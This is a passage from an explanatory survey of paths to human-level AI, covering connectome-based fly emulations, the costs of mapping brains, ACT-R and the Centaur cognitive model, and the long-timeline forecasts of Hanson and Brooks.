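Wiring has been more informative in the fruit fly. In 2024 an international consortium completed a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model from the simple neurons described above. They gave every neuron the same settings and tuned a single constant by trial and error. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies. They also used the model to identify neurons involved in grooming. But most of the virtual brain was inactive during these tests, and the model does not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

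Another 2024 model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the connectome and trained the unknown settings on a visual task. The model's predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed touch and taste signals to the brain model and read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has over 1,000. It turned that activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Software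 already trained to imitate a walking fly then moved the legs. The visual activity in the video had little effect on the virtual fly's behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written in response, argues that three rules could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video: groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a similar test by a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington. The team connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body, used trial-and-error training to link the two, and got the fly to walk. A lifelike walk is therefore no evidence that the brain model is accurate. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and an author of the 2025 report, agreed that the virtual fly was not a full copy. But Brunton's result does not count against Shiu's 2024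 model, because he had not trained that model to behave like a fly.

A newer map may make better tests possible. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of 166,700 neurons that took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The map is the first to include both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, joined through an intact neck. Researchers could use it to model how the nerve cord coordinates the legs, a job Eon left to the trained software. The map also prompted a new round of viral videos, including one of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault found that the creator had trained the model behind that video on one song, and that it failed on others and made little use of what the fly saw.

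#### Mice and humans

The methods used on the fly may not work for mammals. Fly brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines what they do, but Mineault notes that in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. Recording is also far harder in mammals. Microscopes can follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain 17 trillion. Light does not penetrate far into brain tissue, and electrodes damage it.

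Schons expects that researchers will have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned from small animals whose brains they can record almost completely. He calls this speculative. Computing power is less of an obstacle. He estimates that simulating a brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, although moving data between processors would still slow the human simulation.

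### The price of a human connectome

Mapping is the easiest part of emulation to cost. A short summary of the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts the price at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. It treats $1 billion as an affordable budget for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. These budgets allow:

- $1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons = about $14 per mouse neuron
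- $100 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons = about $1.16 per human neuron

If the projection holds, a human connectome would come within budget in about 2030. But Schons puts the recent cost at about $100 per neuron in small animals. If that was the price in 2025, costs had halved about every five years since 1986. To reach $1 per neuron by 2030, they would have to halve every nine months. Mammalian neurons are also bigger and more branched than a fly's. In rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

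The table shows the year in which a human connectome would cost $100 billion, for three rates of decline and two starting prices.

| Yearly fall in cost | From $100 per neuron in 2025 | From $1,000 per neuron in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, the average from 1986 to 2025 | 2059 | 2077 |
| 20%, the average from 1986 if the price is $1 in 2030 | 2045 | 2056 |
| 60%, the rate needed to get from $100 to $1 by 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |

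Much the same data can therefore give a date within five years or one fifty years away. If a funder would pay only $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron. At the slowest rate of decline, that would happen in the 2090s, even from the lower starting price.

The cost of mapping a brain could soon fall steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, an AI system that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would cut the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, or a few dollars per neuron, if proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

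Once proofreading costs almost nothing, though, the price will depend on microscopes, tissue preparation and storage. Schons gets his own estimate of about $100 billion for a human connectome by multiplying the mouse's cost by 1,000. That may be too low, because the cost of imaging depends on volume, and a human brain has around 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. The images would take up at least a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes.

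All of these sums cover only the wiring. They exclude the recordings, the molecular measurements and the work of building and testing a model, so a human connectome in 2030 would not mean a human emulation that year.

### A forecast that came due

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009 that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small piece of rat cortex in detail on an IBM supercomputer. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of two flagship research programmes, each expected to cost about €1 billion over ten years.

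In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and it put more of its effort into brain atlases, databases and computing services for other researchers. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had cost €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. The Swiss government funded Blue Brain separately until it ended in 2024.

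In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. That is one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. A later version had about four million neurons, or some 2% of a rat's brain. The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a research platform called EBRAINS. These are useful to neuroscientists, but Markram had promised a human brain by 2019, and he missed that target by a very large margin.

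In his defence, he was describing what his team could do with enough support, and the Human Brain Project received less money than planned and changed direction. But there was also a technical obstacle, because nobody could map the wiring of a whole mammalian brain in 2009, and nobody has done so since. Blue Brain had to generate most of the connections in its models using statistical rules based on tissue samples, so even the successful models were not copies of a particular rat's brain.

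### The dates researchers give now

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, or between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take another ten years, and the human could take another 20 to 50, which puts the late end of his range in the 2090s. The Allen Institute also describes human emulation as likely a few decades away. Hanson's "century or so" is therefore close to the late end of Schons's range, even though Schons is fairly hopeful.

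Unlike Markram's forecast, his can be tested early. If nobody has a good fly or fish emulation by the mid-2030s, the later dates will no longer be credible. Work on the zebrafish will show how much progress is being made. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval fish as it responded to images, and then scanned the same fish's brain. Schons expected them to finish its connectome in 2026. With both kinds of data from one animal, they can check directly how well wiring predicts activity.

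Other neuroscientists are less confident. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the views of six researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and gives an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the mouse connectome alone. Ila Fiete thinks transferring a mind to a computer could be possible. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine with present knowledge but does not rule it out. Jeffrey Brown says researchers do not agree on how accurate a model would have to be, so they could disagree about whether a given model had reached the goal. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, responded to the fly video by calling for agreed criteria.

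Schons's dates are also for a generic human brain, assembled from measurements of many people. He gives no date for the further step of copying a particular person, with her memories and personality. Some groups start with the individual instead. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reports on a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang. Zhang defines a digital twin brain as a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a model can be only as accurate as those measurements. They propose combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types, and MRI scans of the whole brain.

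The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a similar plan, announced in November, to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years. Other scientists question whether the plan is feasible or useful. A digital twin built mainly from MRI might help doctors predict how a disease will progress, but it would not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of an emulation, because it would lack the person's synaptic wiring.

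### How much could AI speed this up?

AI has already transformed proofreading, and Brown is building AI agents to help reconstruct brain wiring. Better systems could also choose experiments, fit models to data and write simulation software. But Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole project as much as it shortens these parts. Researchers still have to breed animals, record their behaviour, and fix, stain and image tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can go.

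Suppose a project needs 20 years, of which 12 are analysis and eight are sequential laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the project still takes a little over eight years. To shorten it further, researchers would need to run more experiments in parallel, with many more microscopes and robots, or find that a good emulation needs fewer measurements than they thought. AI could help with both, but laboratory mistakes would still be slow to fix. If a brain scan turns out to have missed an essential molecule, the team has to start again with another brain.

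For these dates, Schons assumes that AI helps in some places without transforming the field. If human-level AI arrived in the early 2030s, it could bring a human emulation forward from the late 2040s, provided someone paid for the laboratories. Emulation is much less likely to bring human-level AI forward, since even Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human brain is more than fifteen years after 2031.

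## Can human thinking be modelled without copying the brain?

A faithful model of the mind could reproduce the procedure people follow (Marr's algorithmic level) without including neurons. Psychologists have written programs of this kind since the 1950s. They test the programs against what people say, the mistakes people make and how long people take.

### Programs that think aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The program compares its current position with its goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If it can't apply the operation yet, it sets a new goal of reaching a position where it can.

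Newell and Simon tested whether people work like this by having students think aloud while they turned one logical formula into another by fixed rules. They compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. In a case they published in 1961, the program and a student tried many of the same rules for the same reasons. However, the student also went back to correct an earlier choice, which the program could not do.

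Newell and Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) applied the method to puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R must be odd. They wrote sets of if-then rules that reproduced much of the order in which a particular person made such deductions. But each set described one person solving one kind of puzzle, and people don't mention steps that are too quick or automatic to notice.

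By 1973 Newell was complaining that psychology had many small models of separate experiments and no way of combining them. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) he called for one set of mechanisms to explain all the experiments. This is demanding because a researcher who fits a model of memory to word-list learning must then use the same model, with the same settings, to explain mental arithmetic.

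### How ACT-R works

Psychologists call a program of this kind a cognitive architecture. It provides a fixed set of mental mechanisms, to which a researcher adds the knowledge needed for a task. The best-known architectures are Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and ACT-R, which *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes in detail.

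ACT-R has separate modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of the current goal. The modules can work at the same time, but each passes on its results through a buffer that holds only one item. If-then rules, or "production rules", respond to what is in the buffers. Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. A model of a child adding 36 and 59 might begin like this:

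1. The goal is to add a column, and the digits 6 and 9 are in view. A rule that fits this situation starts a search of memory for their sum.
2. The memory module finds the fact 6 + 9 = 15 and puts it in its buffer.
3. A rule for sums of 10 or more starts the hand writing 5 and records that 1 carries over.
4. While the hand is still moving, another rule turns to the next column.

If several rules fit, the program usually picks the one that has been most useful before. The time needed for step 2 depends on how active the fact is in memory. ACT-R calculates this base-level activation, *B*, from every past use of the fact:

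*B* = ln(*t*<sub>1</sub><sup>−*d*</sup> + *t*<sub>2</sub><sup>−*d*</sup> + … + *t<sub>n</sub>*<sup>−*d*</sup>)

Each *t* is the time since one use, and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. If the child used 6 + 9 = 15 twice, 10 and 100 seconds ago, the recent use contributes 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.316, and the older one contributes 100<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.100. Their sum is 0.416, which has a natural logarithm of −0.88.

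Further equations predict behaviour from activation. Recall takes *F*e<sup>−*B*</sup> seconds and succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>(τ − *B*)/*s*</sup>). Researchers estimate *F*, the threshold τ and the noise *s* from data. The table uses *F* = 0.2, τ = −1.5 and *s* = 0.4 to show what happens if the child doesn't use the fact for another 90 seconds.

| | Now | 90 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
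| Time since each use | 10 and 100 seconds | 100 and 190 seconds |
| Sum of the traces | 0.416 | 0.173 |
| Activation | −0.88 | −1.76 |
| Time to recall | 0.48 seconds | 1.16 seconds |
| Chance of recall | 83% | 34% |

The full theory adds a boost for facts connected with what the person is attending to. The equation fits forgetting curves, and it also roughly matches how the need for information falls with time. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied newspaper headlines, speech to children and Anderson's email, and found that the chance of a word or a correspondent turning up again fell with time much as recall does. A memory that follows the equation therefore makes the facts a person is most likely to need the easiest to recall.

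#### What it fits and what it leaves out

The equation reproduces the well-known findings that people forget quickly at first and then slowly, and that practice helps less as it accumulates. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999) note that the same type of curve describes both how long people take to answer and whether they remember. People who have learned many facts about someone are also slower to confirm any one of them, which ACT-R explains by dividing the boost from thinking of that person among all the facts.

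The fit is worse on longer tasks. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter modelled people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 parts. Their model matched the first four attempts with forgetting switched off, but they had to change the retention equation to get realistic forgetting. *Understanding ACT-R*, a tutorial by an outsider, reports that important definitions, including one for the decay rate, varied between publications without explanation. Researchers who can change such details have more freedom to fit their data than a single fixed theory should allow.

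The larger gap is knowledge. Anderson (1996) argued that the power of human thought comes from using many small units of knowledge at the right moment. In ACT-R, a researcher usually has to write the starting rules and facts for each task by hand, so a model of column addition can't discuss a film. The architecture also explains little about emotion, or about how a child acquires the millions of facts an adult uses without effort.

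### Centaur

A language model, by contrast, has vast knowledge and can attempt almost any task described in words, but nobody designed it to think as people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to make one behave more like people by training it on the results of psychology experiments.

The researchers collected 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In some experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines. In others they memorised digits, judged which of three objects was the odd one out, or steered spaceships towards treasure. The researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict each choice from the text before it. They left those parameters unchanged and trained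 a small additional set, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took five days on a single graphics processor. They called the resulting model Centaur.

Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. They took the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to each choice these people made, then averaged the results. Centaur scored 0.44, where lower is better. This corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−0.44</sup>, or 64%. The table converts the main results in the same way.

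| Test | Centaur | Earlier psychological model | Llama without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| Flying carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Three slot machines; the most similar training tasks had two | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | none available | 15% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, by a useful but not enormous margin. The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally adjust them to each participant. The specialised model for the three-machine task did little better than guessing, which shows how badly a model built for one task can transfer to another.

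Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could predict response times. People tend to answer slowly when they are undecided, so the researchers measured indecision by how evenly Centaur divided its probabilities among the possible choices. A statistical model based on this measure accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 77% with the older models. The 87% includes variation attributed to groupings in the data, such as differences between people, so it overstates Centaur's contribution.

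### The dispute over Centaur

#### Running without a person to follow

In most of these tests, Centaur was given everything a participant had done so far and predicted only the next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 50 times and then, when it stops paying, plays a different one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but it will never switch machines if it plays the game by itself.

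When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone, it sometimes stayed with the first machine long after the odds had reversed. The untrained Llama predicted choices less well, but its switching was closer to that of a simple learning model, which the study used as its standard of comparison instead of human players. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people did, and a specialised model performed better than Centaur.

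Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone, in three experiments, with better results. In one, the "horizon task", people explore an unfamiliar slot machine more if they have many turns left. Centaur won about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur's choices did not change with the number of turns left as people's do. Both results may be right, because the two teams measured different things. But a model that scores about as well as people without showing the pattern the experiment was designed to reveal is not yet a good substitute for a human participant.

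#### A memory with no limit

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that basic human limits do not constrain Centaur. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a *Science* news report, they found that the model could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond.

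The second check is a little unfair, since Centaur can only write down a number and does not react in any ordinary sense. The first is more damaging. Centaur's training data included a test of memory for digits, and it predicted the results of that test better than the specialised model did. But Centaur can look back at every digit in its text, so it had learned how people perform on lists of ordinary length without acquiring the memory limit that causes that performance.

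*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general objection. A theory of memory should rule out some results, and no serious one allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur's method could fit such data as easily as real data, so the paper concludes that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. It also objects that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, but that figure counts all of Llama. Binz and colleagues trained closer to ten per choice, which is still a large number.

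#### Did it read the instructions?

Two other groups suspected that Centaur was picking up patterns in people's sequences of choices without using the task itself. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat specialised models even without the task description. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with a command to always answer J. Centaur still mostly predicted what people had done, and beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

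Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not understand instructions. But its task was to predict a person's behaviour, and the transcript showed that the person was plainly not obeying that instruction. A human observer making the same prediction might have ignored it too. Centaur's predictions also got worse in every altered version, so it had been using some of the removed information.

In the widest test so far, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, eight of these models kept on average 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing, so past choices alone were not enough. But a lack of information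 should only have reduced the models to the level of guessing, so the strangeness of the text probably caused some of the drop.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of their 14 models beat the best ordinary language model in the study, which had no psychological training. Good predictions on familiar experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model has captured something general about people.

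#### What Centaur's authors answer

Marcel Binz agreed in an interview with The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind. He offers it as a benchmark: if Centaur can predict choices that a theory can't, the theory is missing something.

In an example from the 2025 paper, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model proposed that they had counted the good ratings and used the best expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did, especially when people preferred a product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert. The researchers used these cases to revise the rule so that it weighed both considerations together. The revised rule predicted as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand, so it could serve as the explanation. Oh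 and Gobet recommend using Centaur in much the same way, but only for the kinds of experiment in its training data.

The best answer to whether Centaur merely memorised its training tasks is in a newer paper by many of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They collected a larger dataset, from 208,021 participants, and found that Centaur's training improved predictions on tasks outside its training data by a modest average of 0.28 standard deviations.

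Companies first train an ordinary language model to predict text and then train it further to be a helpful assistant or to reason correctly. The main finding is that, in almost every comparison, the second stage made models worse at predicting what people do. The loss was larger in recent generations. One would expect this if people reason with rules of thumb and developers reward right answers. Work that makes AI more capable can thus make it a poorer model of the mind, even though models from the first stage are still becoming more human-like.

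### What would count as success

A faithful model of human thinking should pass at least four tests, and no current model passes all of them.

| Test | ACT-R | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts people in new situations | Only once a researcher has supplied knowledge of the task | Partly; well on some altered tasks, poorly on card sorting |
| Makes the same errors | On many tasks that researchers have modelled | Often when predicting the next choice, unreliably when run alone |
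| Takes the same time | On many modelled tasks, after fitting some settings | No; its uncertainty helps predict which answers are slow |
| Follows the same internal steps | Specifies steps, with partial support from brain scans | No good evidence |

Researchers need to combine the tests, because a model can pass any of the first three for the wrong reasons. Two different sets of rules can produce the same errors and delays. The evidence is strongest if a researcher fixes a model's settings on one group of tasks and then, without changing anything, predicts errors and timing on a very different group. ACT-R was designed for this, but its dependence on hand-written knowledge limits the range of tasks it can cover. Researchers can test Centaur on far more tasks, but not quite the same ones that people did. Many participants saw pictures or worked against the clock, while Centaur received a transcript,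 and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody had given the text versions to people for comparison.

A model's internal steps are the hardest part to compare with a person's. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a language model, as Anthropic did when it studied how Claude adds numbers. For people, they have only spoken reports, eye movements, response times and low-resolution images of brain activity. This evidence is so limited that it would be difficult to recognise a model that did think as people do.

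## Why do some researchers say it will take centuries?

Researchers who expect to wait centuries cite different evidence. The economist Robin Hanson pointed to how slowly AI research had moved, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed to how hard it is to build ordinary human abilities. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that the field still lacked essential ideas, but he concluded only that nobody could say when human-level AI would come, not that it was far off.

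### Extrapolating from twenty years of research

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on reasoning with probabilities, his old speciality. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences as true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked what fraction of the distance to human ability the field had covered in the previous twenty years.

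His own answer, for work on probability, was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. By 2017 he had collected answers from 14 more people at conferences, talks and private meetings, and he names them. He wanted them to judge their field as researchers saw it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes.

If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ *f* years at the same pace:

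- 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years
- 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

Twenty of those years had already passed, so between 180 and 380 remained. Hanson concluded more cautiously that it would probably take at least another century, and maybe a great many. The calculation matches the two to four centuries he gave IEEE Spectrum for AI built without copying a brain. That estimate was for half of the subfields to reach human level, and he thought a broadly capable machine would probably take longer.

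The table shows the same calculation for some of the individual answers. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that meets many conditions at once, as in timetabling.

| Subfield | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level at the start | none |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 |
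| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

Faltings and Rossi work on much the same problems. Faltings thought computers had overtaken people by the early 1990s, while Rossi thought they had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in twenty years. Researchers have no unit for measuring that distance, so these estimates are impressions.

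The sample was also small, and it consisted of people Hanson happened to meet. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that the answers conflicted with surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. She suggested that Hanson might have met people from slow subfields, or people who were hard to impress. A larger survey later asked a similar question. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, extrapolates 372 years from Hanson's answers and 36 from the larger survey's. AI Impacts also warns that a machine might count as human-level once a few subfields reached that level, and that some of the subfields that matter might not exist yet.

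The result also depends on the pace staying constant. Suppose a field has covered 5% in twenty years, or a quarter of a percentage point a year. At that pace, the other 95% takes 380 years. If the pace doubles now and then again every ten years, the field covers another 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in the next four decades and finishes after about 43 years.

Hanson's own respondents began to report such a change. Three of the last four, who answered between 2015 and 2017, said their field had sped up in the past few years, while only one earlier respondent had noticed any acceleration. In the 2016 round of the large researcher surveys, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said it had been faster in the first.

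Cardie's estimate implied that computers would reach human level in language in about 2093, and Kautz's in about 2196. Current language models translate, summarise and answer questions about long documents, which covers much of what language researchers were attempting in the 1990s, so the extrapolation for this subfield was wrong by many decades. No single rate of progress could have predicted both this and the slow progress in robotic grasping. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly and that machine learning has not sped this up.

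The slow subfields matter more under some definitions than others. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it cannot arrive before robots can handle objects as well as people do. Definitions that cover only intellectual work don't require this skill.

#### Hanson's later estimate

Robin Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away in a 2019 interview, summarised in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small steps, and that the current AI boom looked like earlier ones. He reasoned that if progress is steady and nobody knows how far there is to go, the field is unlikely to be within five years of human-level AI.

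A few years later, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave a median estimate of about 2150 for human-level AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. This is sooner than the estimate of two to four centuries, but it also allows for brain emulation, which he thought slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

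One of his reasons was that he had noticed dramatic AI demonstrations appearing every decade. When he read about some in 1983, he decided that human-level AI must be near and left graduate school to work on it. His other reason was that only a tiny share of what the world pays for work went to AI systems, and that this share was rising slowly.

Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust a demonstration, but they give little reason to doubt a machine that is already doing the work. AI's share of all pay is a poor early warning because employers adopt machines after the machines become capable. The share can also stay small until late. If it started at 0.1% and doubled every year, it would still be below 2% after four years and would pass half after nine.

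### What people find easy

Brooks's estimate of "well over 100 years" in IEEE Spectrum covered consciousness as well as intelligence. He gave 50 to 100 years for machines that matched dogs. He is just as doubtful about capability alone. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews by Martin Ford, 18 people guessed when AGI would arrive. Kurzweil's 2029 was the earliest date and Brooks's 2200 the latest. A year later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

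#### Evolution and bodies

In 1991 Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive and move, but comparatively little time to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that perceiving and moving were the hard part. People overlook this because they do both without effort. A four-year-old can walk through a cluttered house she has never seen and open doors with unfamiliar handles, and Brooks knows of no robot that can.

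He also thinks many companies misunderstand what having a body involves. A robot that helps an old man out of bed has to feel how heavily he is leaning on it and adjust its force from moment to moment. Brooks complains that companies train robots as if they were characters in a video game, with forces and inertia left out or cancelled. He has some authority here because he co-founded a company that has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots.

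Machines learned to write essays and software before they could tidy a bedroom, which is broadly the order the argument from evolution predicted. But Brooks also expected reasoning to be simple only once a machine could cope with the physical world, and language models learned to reason from text without bodies. If reasoning is the easy part, the argument gives no reason to expect machines to master intellectual work late. It does support later dates for HLMI, which includes physical work.

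#### Performance and competence

Brooks (2017) argued that when people see a machine perform a task, they credit it with all the competence a person would need for the same task. Someone who can label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" can also say whether a Frisbee is edible and whether a three-month-old baby could play, but the image-labelling programs of the time could do neither. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) made the same point about chess programs, which could beat any human but could not explain why a move was good.

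This warning about drawing conclusions from one test is still sound. Centaur, for example, could predict a gambler's next choice without being able to play the game as people do. But Brooks's examples are out of date, because current language models can answer his questions about Frisbees. In 2017 he also wrote that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports that AI systems can now often complete very large programming jobs if the results are easy to check. Brooks had not forecast how long the gap would last, but he used it as evidence that AI was a long way from doing AI research. Because the gap closed within a decade, it is weak evidence for a wait of centuries.

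#### Driving as a minimum

In 2019 Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because a machine with human-level abilities should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. By this reasoning, AGI would take at least that long.

The conclusion follows only if AGI has to include driving, and many people who do excellent intellectual work cannot drive. Urmson's meaning is also uncertain. Readers of the essay quoted an interview in which he expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the longer period applied to cars that could drive anywhere without help. If it described the spread instead, Brooks had treated a forecast of how long adoption would take as the minimum time needed to develop the capability.

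### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic. The table gives the main predictions about AI, robots and driverless taxis.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in January 2026 | Result |
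|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Right on the date |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Demonstration not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Fluent agents, but without adequate memory in his view | Too optimistic, by his own marking |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Eight years too pessimistic, though he disputes this |
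| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five cities | On course |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None | Right |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | None | Right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress | Open |

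Some of Brooks's markings of his own predictions are debatable. He admits he did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models, which are themselves a form of deep learning. He may have marked himself too harshly on conversation, since by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats.

He denies that Waymo's taxis are truly driverless, because remote staff help when a car is stuck. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his view. Waymo's cars asked for human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that the requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Even so, passengers could take a taxi with nobody at the wheel eight years before his date.

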